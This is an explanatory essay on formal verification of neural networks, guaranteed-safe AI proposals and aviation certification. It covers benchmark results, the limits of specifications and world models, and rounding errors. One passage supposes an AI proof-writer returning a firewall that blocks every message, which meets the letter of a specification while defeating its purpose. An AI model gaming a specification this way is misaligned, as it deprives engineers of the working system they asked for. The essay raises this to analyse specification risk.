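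Each image benchmark starts from an individual picture. For the transformer networks, each of the picture's 3,072 colour values may change by up to 1/255 of the full range in either direction, which is one brightness step on an ordinary screen. A proof for one picture therefore covers at most (2/255)^3,072 of all possible images, or about one part in 10^6,468. This fraction makes the problem look worse than it is, because nearly all possible images are noise.

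The metaroom benchmark tests a network that recognises objects in a room while the camera moves. Typical instances allow the camera to move by 0.01 millimetres or turn by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 94 of the 100 properties. With movement intervals of this size, covering one metre in a straight line would take 50,000 proofs, and covering every position in a cubic metre would take about 10^14. These counts exclude camera rotation and changes in furniture or lighting.

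Collision avoidance lies between the two. Its specifications cover substantial ranges of encounters, but not the whole state space.

### Placing an image generator before the network

One way to reduce the dimension of an image problem is to place a second network, an image generator, in front of the network under test. The taxiing benchmark in the table does this for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The generator produces such images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers, each between −0.8 and 0.8, that account for changes in the surroundings.

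The verifier treats the generator g and the controller f as a single network, f(g(z)), with four inputs. The property to be verified is that the controller's output stays close to that of a piecewise-linear model that is easier to analyse. Six of the seven tools settled all 60 instances, each finding 59 proofs and one counterexample.

Another benchmark, cGAN, uses a generator with five inputs to produce images of a vehicle ahead at a chosen distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks whether this estimate is close to the chosen distance. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters. Three tools settled all 21 instances, proving nine and finding counterexamples for 12. A counterexample does not show which network is wrong, and a proof shows only that the networks agree, not that either is accurate for real vehicles.

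The proofs for the taxiing aircraft have the same limit. They cover only the images that the generator can produce, which form a surface of at most four dimensions in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. If the generator cannot produce a wet taxiway or a parked fuel truck, the proofs do not cover the controller's response to one. Even an ordinary camera image will almost never match a generated one exactly.

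Engineers could measure this gap with field data by recording images on real taxiways and calculating how far each is from the closest generated image. To extend the guarantee to the real images, they would also need to prove that the controller's output changes little between each real image and its closest generated one. This is a local robustness problem in which every pixel can vary, so the verifier would again have to handle the full input dimension.

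### Controllers in a loop

The properties so far concern a single pass through a network. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers an unranked, friendly competition on controllers that run in a loop. Four tools worked on 12 benchmarks, each combining a neural network with equations for a physical system. The tools take a set of initial states and calculate a range that contains every state the system can reach at each later moment.

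The verifier CORA proved 14 of its 23 instances, found violations in seven and left two undecided. One proof shows that an adaptive cruise control system keeps a safe distance for five seconds when the car ahead suddenly slows down, given initial speeds that vary by less than 1 percent. Another covers a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables, although six of these always start at zero. For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded only after its developers reduced the range of each of the four starting variables to 40 percent of its intended width, leaving less than 3 percent of the original starting set.

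Verification can fail in a control loop even when the system has few inputs. A spacecraft-docking benchmark has only four state variables, and its simulated flights looked stable, but the range CORA calculated became too large over the 40-second flight to prove anything. Each step starts from a range that is already slightly too large and adds its own overestimate, so the errors can build up. This fits the mathematical result of Bournez and colleagues that verification requires more computation as the number of steps grows.

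Results can also depend on how the model represents human choices. In one benchmark, a network advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations that follow the advice. Sasaki and colleagues tested four initial rates of descent. When the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, CORA proved that the aircraft stayed apart for two of the four rates. When the pilot always chose the worst acceleration allowed, CORA proved this for only one rate and found violations for the other three.

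The training method can make a controller much easier to verify. The navigation benchmark has two controllers of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one with standard training, which uses single points, and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states.

### What more computing buys

Memory is one limit on verifying larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take up about 4 gigabytes, before the verifier stores any bounds. They tested two ways of dividing the work between two GPUs.

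The first method divides both the weights and the bound calculations across GPUs. For a network with one layer divided this way, it reduced the peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. For deeper networks, the implementation uses interval bounds in some places, which makes the results much looser. On a six-layer digit classifier, the bounds differed by as much as 792 from their single-GPU values. They were still sound, but would be too loose to prove much.

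The second method stores half of the weights on each of two GPUs and assembles each layer only when the verifier needs it. The bounds were identical to those from one GPU, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks. This saving disappeared once the verifier began to split cases, because the method does not divide the adjustable slopes. For the digit classifier, the slopes for all the cases take up about 1.5 gigabytes, compared with about 1.5 megabytes for the weights.

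The same experiment gives an idea of how much additional memory could help. With batches of 512 cases, the verifier handled 6,236 cases in ten rounds and used 212 megabytes. With batches of 4,096, it handled eight times as many cases (49,888) with about seven times the memory (1,537 megabytes). But each further split doubles the number of cases if the verifier cannot discard any. Handling eight times as many cases then allows only three more splits, and handling a thousand times as many allows about ten, while networks for photographs can have many thousands of units.

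Better bounds can reduce the number of splits, and some benchmarks test this directly. The sat_relu benchmark encodes 100 random 3-SAT logic puzzles, half of them solvable, as networks, much like the construction in the NP-completeness proof. Each puzzle has at most 100 variables. Three tools settled all 100 instances. PyRAT found solutions to all 50 solvable puzzles but proved that only nine of the other 50 had none. SobolBox, which uses sampling and optimisation instead of sound bounds, solved only ten instances and received 33 penalties.

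Another benchmark, relusplitter, contains existing networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function but be harder to verify. The tool nnenum, which had settled every collision-avoidance instance, settled 10.9 percent of this benchmark, while α,β-CROWN settled 77.7 percent. Some of the original networks are image classifiers, so the rewriting does not account for all of nnenum's drop. But the difficulty of verification depends on how a network represents a function as well as on the function itself.

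Troxell and colleagues take this further by constructing networks that are robust by design, so that they know the right answer before any verifier runs. One construction uses pairs of units that receive the same signal s with slightly different constants, for example

ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s).

This difference is never negative, because a larger input never gives a smaller output. But if s lies between −1 and 1, interval bounds allow it to be as low as −1, and even the best linear bounds of the kind described above allow −0.45. With many such pairs, these errors add up, and a verifier may have to split on one pair after another to remove them, although a person can prove the property for any number of pairs in one line.

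In another construction, the first layers map every input in the permitted box to the same point, so the network's output cannot change within the box, whatever the later layers do. Troxell and colleagues can make those later layers as large as they like to give the verifier more work, while the proof of robustness stays just as short. They tested five leading verifiers and found that different constructions exposed different weaknesses, including problems with numerical tolerances and a programming error.

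Benchmarks with known answers also expose false proofs. Every property in SoundnessBench, part of the 2025 competition, was false, but the counterexamples are hard for standard searches to find. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 but wrongly declared 12 properties proved, and CORA wrongly declared 18 proved. More computation would not necessarily correct such errors.

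## What a proof about a network leaves out

To prove that a car's camera network detects pedestrians, an engineer has to supply the property to be proved, a model of the streets where the car drives, and an exact description of the computation that runs in the car. This would be true even if a verifier could settle any property of any network instantly and without errors.

### Writing the property down

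To prove that a network outputs "pedestrian" for every image that contains a pedestrian, a verifier needs those images defined by a list of conditions on the 150,528 numbers that make up each image. As with Bollig's pictures of dogs, nobody can write those conditions. Seshia and colleagues think that some learned components may be impossible to specify, and not only those that recognise images.

Engineers can use substitutes for a formal definition of "pedestrian", but a proof based on one would establish something different. A set of labelled photographs specifies the right answer only for those photographs. A second network could define "pedestrian", but a proof would then show only that the two networks agree, as in the cGAN benchmark.

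Proofs about language classifiers have the same problem. Kaulen and colleagues describe safeNLP, the competition benchmark with 30 inputs, part of which concerns chatbots that must disclose that they are not human when asked. The benchmark's designers take a sentence, produce variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing, convert each variant into 30 numbers, and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The property to prove is that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. A proof covers infinitely many points, but almost none of them correspond to a sentence, and a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box.

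Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system instead of the learned component. For a car, the property could be that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. This is much easier to write because it does not mention images. But proving it requires an environment model that specifies which images the camera might deliver when a pedestrian is five metres ahead, and nobody has been able to define that set.

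General-purpose systems are even harder to specify. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and when, so a formal definition of harm would need a very detailed model of the world. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs from the network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

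A measurable stand-in for harm may work well in ordinary use but fail once a system optimises for it. Learning the specification from human choices does not solve this. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit several accounts of what people want.

Some useful specifications are short. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. It also mentions that, for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A lock with that code could satisfy the specification, but the specification is only useful if outsiders do not know or guess the code, which is an assumption about the world.

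### The world as modelled

Formal verification had its early successes with systems such as device drivers, which interact with their surroundings through a well-defined interface. Engineers could model the environment as able to do anything the interface allowed, so a proof covered whatever it actually did. Seshia and colleagues explain that in traffic, this model produces too many false alarms to be useful.

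For example, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop. If the model lets pedestrians step out anywhere, one may step out 5 metres ahead, and a controller can avoid a collision only by driving much more slowly. The engineer might therefore assume that nobody steps out less than 15 metres ahead. The absence of collisions can then be proved if the car reacts within about 0.2 seconds, but the proof covers only streets where pedestrians behave that way and the road is dry. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the car needs about 24 metres to stop.

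Seshia and colleagues suggest designing systems that identify the assumptions behind their own proofs and monitor them during operation. A car could then slow down when an assumption fails. They report that automatic methods can find such assumptions in simple cases. But a monitor can only track variables that someone has included, and listing all the relevant ones may be impossible in rush-hour traffic.

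Dalrymple and colleagues show how errors in the model weaken a guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then satisfies the property in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If each step lasts a tenth of a second and ε is one in a million, the guarantee is 96.5 percent for one hour of driving and only 2.7 percent for 100 hours. The car may be much safer than the proof shows, since a wrong model does not always lead to an accident. A guarantee of 99 percent for 100 hours requires an ε of about 3 in a billion. Engineers have to estimate ε by comparing the model with records of what actually happened, because more computing cannot determine it.

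### The network that runs

Most proofs treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, while the computer that runs it rounds after almost every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives an example with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1).

In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. The denominator should be 16.00000286, but no 32-bit number has that value, so the computer rounds it up to 16.00000381, which makes the result too small. A proof that the formula never decreases therefore does not hold for the program that computes it.

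The order of operations can also change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0, while 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 equals 1. A large network adds up thousands of products at a time, in an order that can depend on the hardware and software. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proved that a verifier that is sound for a network with exact arithmetic need not be sound for the deployed network.

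In the 2025 verification competition, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, which the organisers had not seen in earlier years. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results. One counts only counterexamples that violate the property exactly on the evaluation machine, and the other allows a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place. The tolerance also overturned 382 of the proofs claimed by SobolBox, which does not use sound bounds.

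A tolerance also changes the property being checked. A property can be true as written but false once its limits are relaxed, so one tool could correctly prove the original while another correctly refuted the relaxed version. The organisers of the 2026 neural network verification competition fixed the software versions used to check counterexamples and required a counterexample to violate the property exactly before it could overturn another tool's proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* acknowledges that these rules make the verdicts reproducible, but that borderline cases still depend on the implementation.

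The alternative is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with about 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict in 11 percent of cases and a wrong one in 3 percent. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

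Unlimited computing power would help more with rounding error than with pedestrians or traffic, because a program and its number format have an exact mathematical description. Engineers can also keep the hardware and the order of operations constant, or prove a property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error. The physical machine can still behave differently from its description. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

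### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Tegmark and Omohundro nevertheless want proof to be the main way of controlling advanced AI. They propose that AI systems discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code, with a machine-checkable proof that the code meets its specification. Secure hardware would run only code that has such a proof. Humans would remain responsible for the specifications, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems of this kind will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Their plan therefore avoids having to verify large networks, provided that someone can turn what a network has learned into code.

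Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a broader family of approaches. Each combines a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm never occurs. They grade each part by how much safety it would provide:

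| Part | A low level | A middle level | The highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1: a learned simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: a causal model that experts have fully audited | 5: no model needed, because the property holds in all possible worlds |
| Specification | 1: human judges follow their intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
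| Verifier | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

A sound proof of local robustness would reach level 9 for verification, but its specification is only level 3, and it usually has no world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case for guarantees with the weakness of testing. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months before release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. But bridge engineers use approximate models, measured loads and safety margins, so this history supports models with limits set by measurement at least as much as it supports formal proof.

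Critics argued in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. One of their examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check its software for internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

The critics also argued that the most serious threats are too complex to model. In their view, proving that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless to people would require simulating the human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life. Even a perfect simulation would need initial measurements that do not exist. Mapping about one-millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They accept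 that a molecule's toxicity cannot be worked out from the laws of physics alone, because it also depends on facts about human cells.

Defenders of the proposals reply that engineers can design systems so that a proof is possible, rather than trying to verify whatever already exists. Some small-scale evidence supports this. The robot controller in Sasaki and colleagues' navigation benchmark, for example, was much quicker to verify after a different kind of training. Nobody has shown a similar gain for a network that recognises pedestrians, and easier proofs would not supply the missing specification.

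Defenders also say that the critics attacked broader properties than those proposed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of sequences rather than a simulated body. The reply is fair for that example, although a dangerous sequence missing from the list would still get through. But the critics' objections apply in full to the much broader aims in both papers. Tegmark and Omohundro describe biochemical design systems that produce only designs provably safe for humans. Dalrymple and colleagues describe household robots that must ensure no harm comes to people, and a medical system that relies on a model of the human body.

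The two kinds of property differ in how much of the outside world they involve. A programmer can prove that a robot's software never runs two motors in opposite directions. Proving that the same software never triggers an unknown fault in someone else's database would require a model of that database, including the fault.

Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. This is an advantage because people can compare explicit assumptions with observations. They also argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing because a planner needs only one route that works and can correct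 itself along the way, while a guarantee has to cover everything that might happen, using a model people can check.

### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the largest test of these ideas, its Safeguarded AI programme, under Dalrymple in 2024. The programme, which has since changed direction, originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that check its actions.

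ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why the agency stopped a planned track to train specialised AI. General models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to gain many of the necessary skills without it. The programme would instead build better tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

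Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, confirms the change in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026. She reports that the programme decided to move £18 million from the cancelled track to the tools. She thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

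Cybersecurity suits formal proof because much of a program's environment is other software, which also has an exact description. A precedent comes from an earlier US military research programme, in which verified software components on real systems, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, where physical models matter more. The thesis acknowledges the problem, which critics raised in 2024, that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it concerns the system in front of them.

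### Proofs written by AI

Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. In 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of very large theorems, and the same skills apply to software. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove several security properties of Signal, a protocol for encrypted messages, in a four-week project. The agents found no new weaknesses in the parts they checked. When the researchers gave them older versions with known faults, the agents identified the faults and showed that those versions could not pass verification.

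The project covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app. People contributed and reviewed work at key stages, and earlier formal work by the Signal Foundation made the task faster. It was therefore a favourable case, in which experts had already spent years working out what the protocol should guarantee.

Famous theorems are similarly favourable cases for AI-written proofs. Mathematicians agree on what the statement means, and nearly all the work is in the proof. A small, trusted program can check each step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. For a pedestrian detector, most of the difficulty is in specifying what to prove. Making proofs easier to produce also does not remove the computational limits, since some true properties of networks may have no short proof.

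As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in the specification matter more. Suppose an engineer asks for a firewall that never lets an unauthorised message through. An AI could return a firewall that blocks every message, with a flawless proof that it meets the specification. The engineer would have to add that authorised messages must get through, and then define "authorised". Ammann expects that as proof scales up, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to examine carefully.

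Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two versions differ. One version might require a car to stay at least a metre from every person at all times, and another only while the car is moving. If a pedestrian walks up to a car stopped at a red light, the car violates the first rule but not the second. An AI could find this case in seconds, but people have to decide which rule they want.

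The greatest benefit of faster proofs for physical systems may be that engineers can repeat them. When a proof takes years, engineers have good reason to leave its assumptions alone. If a new proof takes days, they can correct the model and check whether the property still holds whenever field data contradict the model, for example when cars record longer braking distances on wet leaves than it allows.

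## Certification of aircraft and of small learned controllers

Aircraft engineers have corrected their models with field data since the 1930s. Before an airliner may carry passengers, its manufacturer must show the authorities that it meets published safety rules in all conditions crews are allowed to fly it in. A few quantities describe those conditions for the structure.

### The flight envelope

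The flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes and load factors at which a crew may fly an aircraft, given its weight and balance. The load factor is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. It is 1 in steady level flight and 2 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees. Balance is the position of the centre of gravity, which depends on where the passengers, cargo and fuel are.

At low speed, the wing's maximum lift limits the load. This maximum grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft that stalls at 120 knots in level flight cannot reach a load factor of 2.5 below about 190 knots. At higher speeds, the structure must withstand the manoeuvres in the rules, which for most large airliners cover load factors from −1 to 2.5. The envelope ends at the design dive speed, which crews do not reach in normal service.

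US and European rules call the highest load expected in service the limit load, and both set a factor of safety of 1.5. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and 1.5 times that load for at least three seconds without breaking. A wing designed for a limit load factor of 2.5 must survive 3.75. The extra 50% covers flaws in materials and workmanship, errors in calculation and occasional loads above the limit. Nobody derived the factor from a target probability of failure. It entered US practice in the 1930s, and regulators have had little reason to change it after decades of aircraft in service.

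In 2006, Airbus bent the wings of an A380 test airframe upwards until one broke at about 1.45 times the limit load, 3 percent short of the requirement. Airbus reinforced the wing and showed by calculation that it would now meet the requirement. Regulators could trust the calculation partly because the test had shown how closely the model predicted a real fracture.

The test applied one pattern of load to one airframe, but it also covered smaller loads of the same pattern, just as a bridge that holds a heavy truck will hold a lighter one. Engineers have to cover the other patterns by calculation. The rules require them to examine enough points on and within the envelope to find the greatest load on each part of the structure, at each critical altitude and from the lightest to the heaviest weight. Five quantities with ten values each give only 100,000 cases, and stress usually changes gradually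 from one case to the next. An image classifier has far more input quantities, and its output can change abruptly between similar inputs.

### Gust loads and airline records

Pilots choose their manoeuvres but not the weather. When an aircraft flying at speed V meets an upward gust of speed U, the air strikes the wing at a steeper angle, by about U/V, and lift increases. The load factor rises by

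Δn = K · ρ · V · U · a / (2 · W/S),

where ρ is the density of the air, a is the rate at which lift grows with the angle, and W/S is the aircraft's weight divided by its wing area. K is a correction below 1, because the gust builds up gradually and the aircraft starts to rise with it.

An airliner is flying at 150 metres per second near sea level, with a wing loading of 5,700 newtons per square metre, a lift-curve slope a of 5 per radian and a gust alleviation factor K of 0.8. A gust of 15 metres per second raises its load factor from 1 to about 2. At half the weight, with K at about 0.72, the same gust would raise the load factor to about 2.7. The lighter aircraft's wing carries less total lift, but its engine mounts have to withstand a greater acceleration, so engineers need to check both weights.

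Aerodynamic theory does not supply the value of U in the formula. From 1933, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, collected records from airliner instruments that plotted acceleration against airspeed by scratching a smoked glass plate with a stylus. In NACA Report 1206, Kermit Pratt and Walter Walker re-evaluated the records from 1933 to 1950 with a formula of this kind. For decades afterwards, US rules required large aircraft to withstand a gust of 50 feet (15 metres) per second at cruising speed at lower altitudes. The present rules start from 56 feet per second at sea level and require engineers to try gusts of many lengths.

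These records cover only the weather that airline pilots flew through. Pilots avoided storms when they could, just as drivers of overloaded trucks may have avoided the scales in Ontario. This bias is harmless as long as later crews avoid storms equally well. It would matter for an aircraft operated differently, such as a drone that does not detect storms.

### Engine shutdown rates

From 1953, US rules required twin-engine airliners to stay close enough to a suitable airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine. Since 1985, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has allowed longer distances for aircraft whose engines prove reliable in service. The distance allowed depends on how often the engines shut down in flight across the world fleet. The rate may be at most 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for routes up to 120 minutes from an airport, 0.02 for up to 180 minutes and 0.01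 for longer distances.

On the usual route to approval, the fleet must first accumulate 250,000 engine hours. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, engineers would expect five in that time, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. They could not check this way whether a fleet meets the target for catastrophic failures, about one in 10^9 flight hours.

If each engine stops in flight 0.02 times per 1,000 hours, the chance that one of two engines stops during a given hour is 4 × 10^−5. The chance that the other stops during a three-hour diversion is 6 × 10^−5. Multiplying these gives a 2.4 × 10^−9 chance of losing both engines for each hour flown that far from an airport. But the multiplication is valid only if the engines fail independently. Contaminated fuel can stop both, and so can a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. US rules therefore restrict assigning one mechanic to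 the same job on both engines during a single maintenance visit.

### Requirements, traceability and coverage in software

Software does not wear out or bend, so its certification relies on a different kind of evidence. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers write down what the software must do, refine this into detailed requirements, and write code to meet them. Traceability means they can link each piece of code to a requirement and each requirement to the tests that check it. Engineers also check how the software copes with invalid inputs, failed equipment and degraded sensor data, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains.

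Structural coverage measures how much of the code these tests have run. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for. The standard requires more coverage as the possible consequences of a failure get worse. At the strictest level, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, engineers must show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own.

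Suppose thrust reversers may open only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. Three tests are enough: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. For ten conditions joined by "and", it is enough to test 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations. Testing so few is reasonable when a programmer wrote each condition for a reason that a reviewer can check.

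Code coverage fails as a check on a neural network. The program is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU, so a single input runs practically every line. Cofer (2023), in the Collins Aerospace presentation *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, concludes that 100 percent coverage is too easy to reach and cannot reveal unintended behaviour or a shortage of training data.

Checking that tests turn each unit both on and off helps little. If each of 300 units is on for a random half of all inputs, 20 random tests will almost certainly put every unit in both states but can cover at most 20 of the on-off patterns. Tests can also turn each of three units on and off without ever turning all three off together, the combination in which Bollig's second network gave its badly wrong answer.

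Traceability has a similar problem. Nobody chose an individual weight to meet a requirement, so Cofer calls the traceability objectives irrelevant for networks. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing standards to the same change, which is that development now starts from data instead of requirements.

The dimension of a safety property is the number of quantities it depends on, including any that the program stores from earlier steps, and is separate from the length of the code. An airliner's software can run to millions of lines, but a rule that the flight controls never command a load factor above 2.5 may depend only on speed, altitude, weight and the position of the pilot's controls. A safety property of a 30-line program that runs a neural network on a camera image may depend on 150,528 pixel values.

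### The ACAS Xu networks

The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified are learned, but each has only five inputs. Large airliners already carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, and engineers have been developing a successor, ACAS X, that calculates the best advisory for each situation in advance and stores the results in a table. For the unmanned version, ACAS Xu, the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks that were candidates to replace it need less than 3 megabytes in total.

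The table also gives engineers a reference answer for every situation on its grid, which designers of a pedestrian detector lack. It cannot show how a network behaves between the grid points, and Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to check this.

Their smallest example is a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x. The question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5.

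Reluplex treats the sum entering each unit and the output leaving it as separate variables, all starting at 0. The network's output is too small, so the solver raises it to 0.5, which requires raising the first unit's output to 0.5. That unit's sum is still 0, which violates the ReLU, so the solver raises the sum to 0.5. Because the sum equals x, x also becomes 0.5. The second unit's sum is now −0.5 and its output is still 0, which satisfies its ReLU. All the constraints hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution. The solver found it without splitting any unit into on and off cases. On the real networks, it split a unit only after repairing it five times.

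Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, each with a solution to find. Within four hours per question, the best of the others solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds. They then checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the proofs |
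| 2. Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | all proved | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in three other regions | 1 each | all proved | 50, 28 and 5.5 hours |
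| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

The settled cases took about ten days of computing in total. The 35 violations of property 2 were due to a problem with the property. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable. This is reasonable for research, but in certification engineers would have to correct the requirement and justify the change. The violation of property 8 was a real discrepancy with the table, and simulations had also revealed it.

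Later tools are much faster. In the 2025 competition, three tools settled every collision-avoidance question, with about two minutes allowed for each. They also settled the five questions on which Reluplex had run out of time. Some of the speedup comes from faster hardware.

Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, which also weakens the 2017 proofs as evidence for certification. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

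Proving all ten properties would not show that two aircraft stay apart, because each property concerns a single advisory. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) addresses this by combining five of the 45 networks, those for aircraft at the same altitude, with the equations of flight and the logic that switches between networks. Two verification tools guaranteed the aircraft's safety in every scenario the study proposed, despite uncertainty about its starting position. This guarantee is much closer to what a regulator needs, although it covers only those scenarios.

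### A Boeing network trained in simulation

ACAS Xu was a favourable case because its networks imitate a table, which serves as a reference. Cofer also describes the analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network that had no such reference. It learned by trial and error in a simulator, with a penalty for coming within 2,000 metres of another aircraft and a reward for returning to its route. The network has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output, the rate of turn. It had already flown in a controlled experiment with two small aircraft.

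Cofer and two colleagues analysed what the network does at the moment when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart, and did not try to verify whole flights. If both aircraft fly at the same speed, the distance shrinks or grows depending on how the commanded turn compares with the difference between their headings. This gives linear conditions that Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can check. The aircraft can turn by at most 3 degrees in a second, so the analysis covered only heading differences of less than 3 degrees, where the network could still prevent a violation.

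The verifier found violations at every intruder angle the researchers sampled between 0 and 180 degrees. The network behaved as they expected in only one of six standard encounters, which included a head-on approach. At one test point, a change of 0.02 in the scaled inputs switched the network's command from a strong left turn to a right turn.

The researchers attribute this to training that rarely reached the 2,000-metre boundary, which gave the network little practice there. Field data from a well-run fleet have the same gap, because crews and controllers that avoid danger produce few records of what happens near it.

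The results do not establish how often the Boeing network would fail in flight. A counterexample can be any combination of inputs within the stated ranges, including one that an aircraft might never reach from a normal starting position. The researchers suggested tracing the violations back to earlier states to check whether an aircraft could reach them, and training the network on the counterexamples.

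Engineers can also protect an aircraft from a network they have not verified. In a demonstration by Collins and Boeing, a conventional planner calculated a backup to the network's route. A monitor predicted where each route would take the aircraft relative to the intruder and could switch to the backup. The tests included a deliberately defective network. This works because the distance between two predicted paths is low-dimensional, so ordinary software can calculate it from reported positions. A monitor for a network that detects runways in camera images would need an independent way to locate the runway.

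Cofer proposes that regulators start with two groups of applications. In the first, a failure would have only minor consequences, so regulators could treat the network like other software and test it against its requirements. The second covers more critical functions, even those where failure could be catastrophic, but only for networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, which excludes images. For this group, the applicant would have to rule out unintended behaviour by formal verification, other mathematical methods or extremely dense testing.

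### Coverage for learned vision

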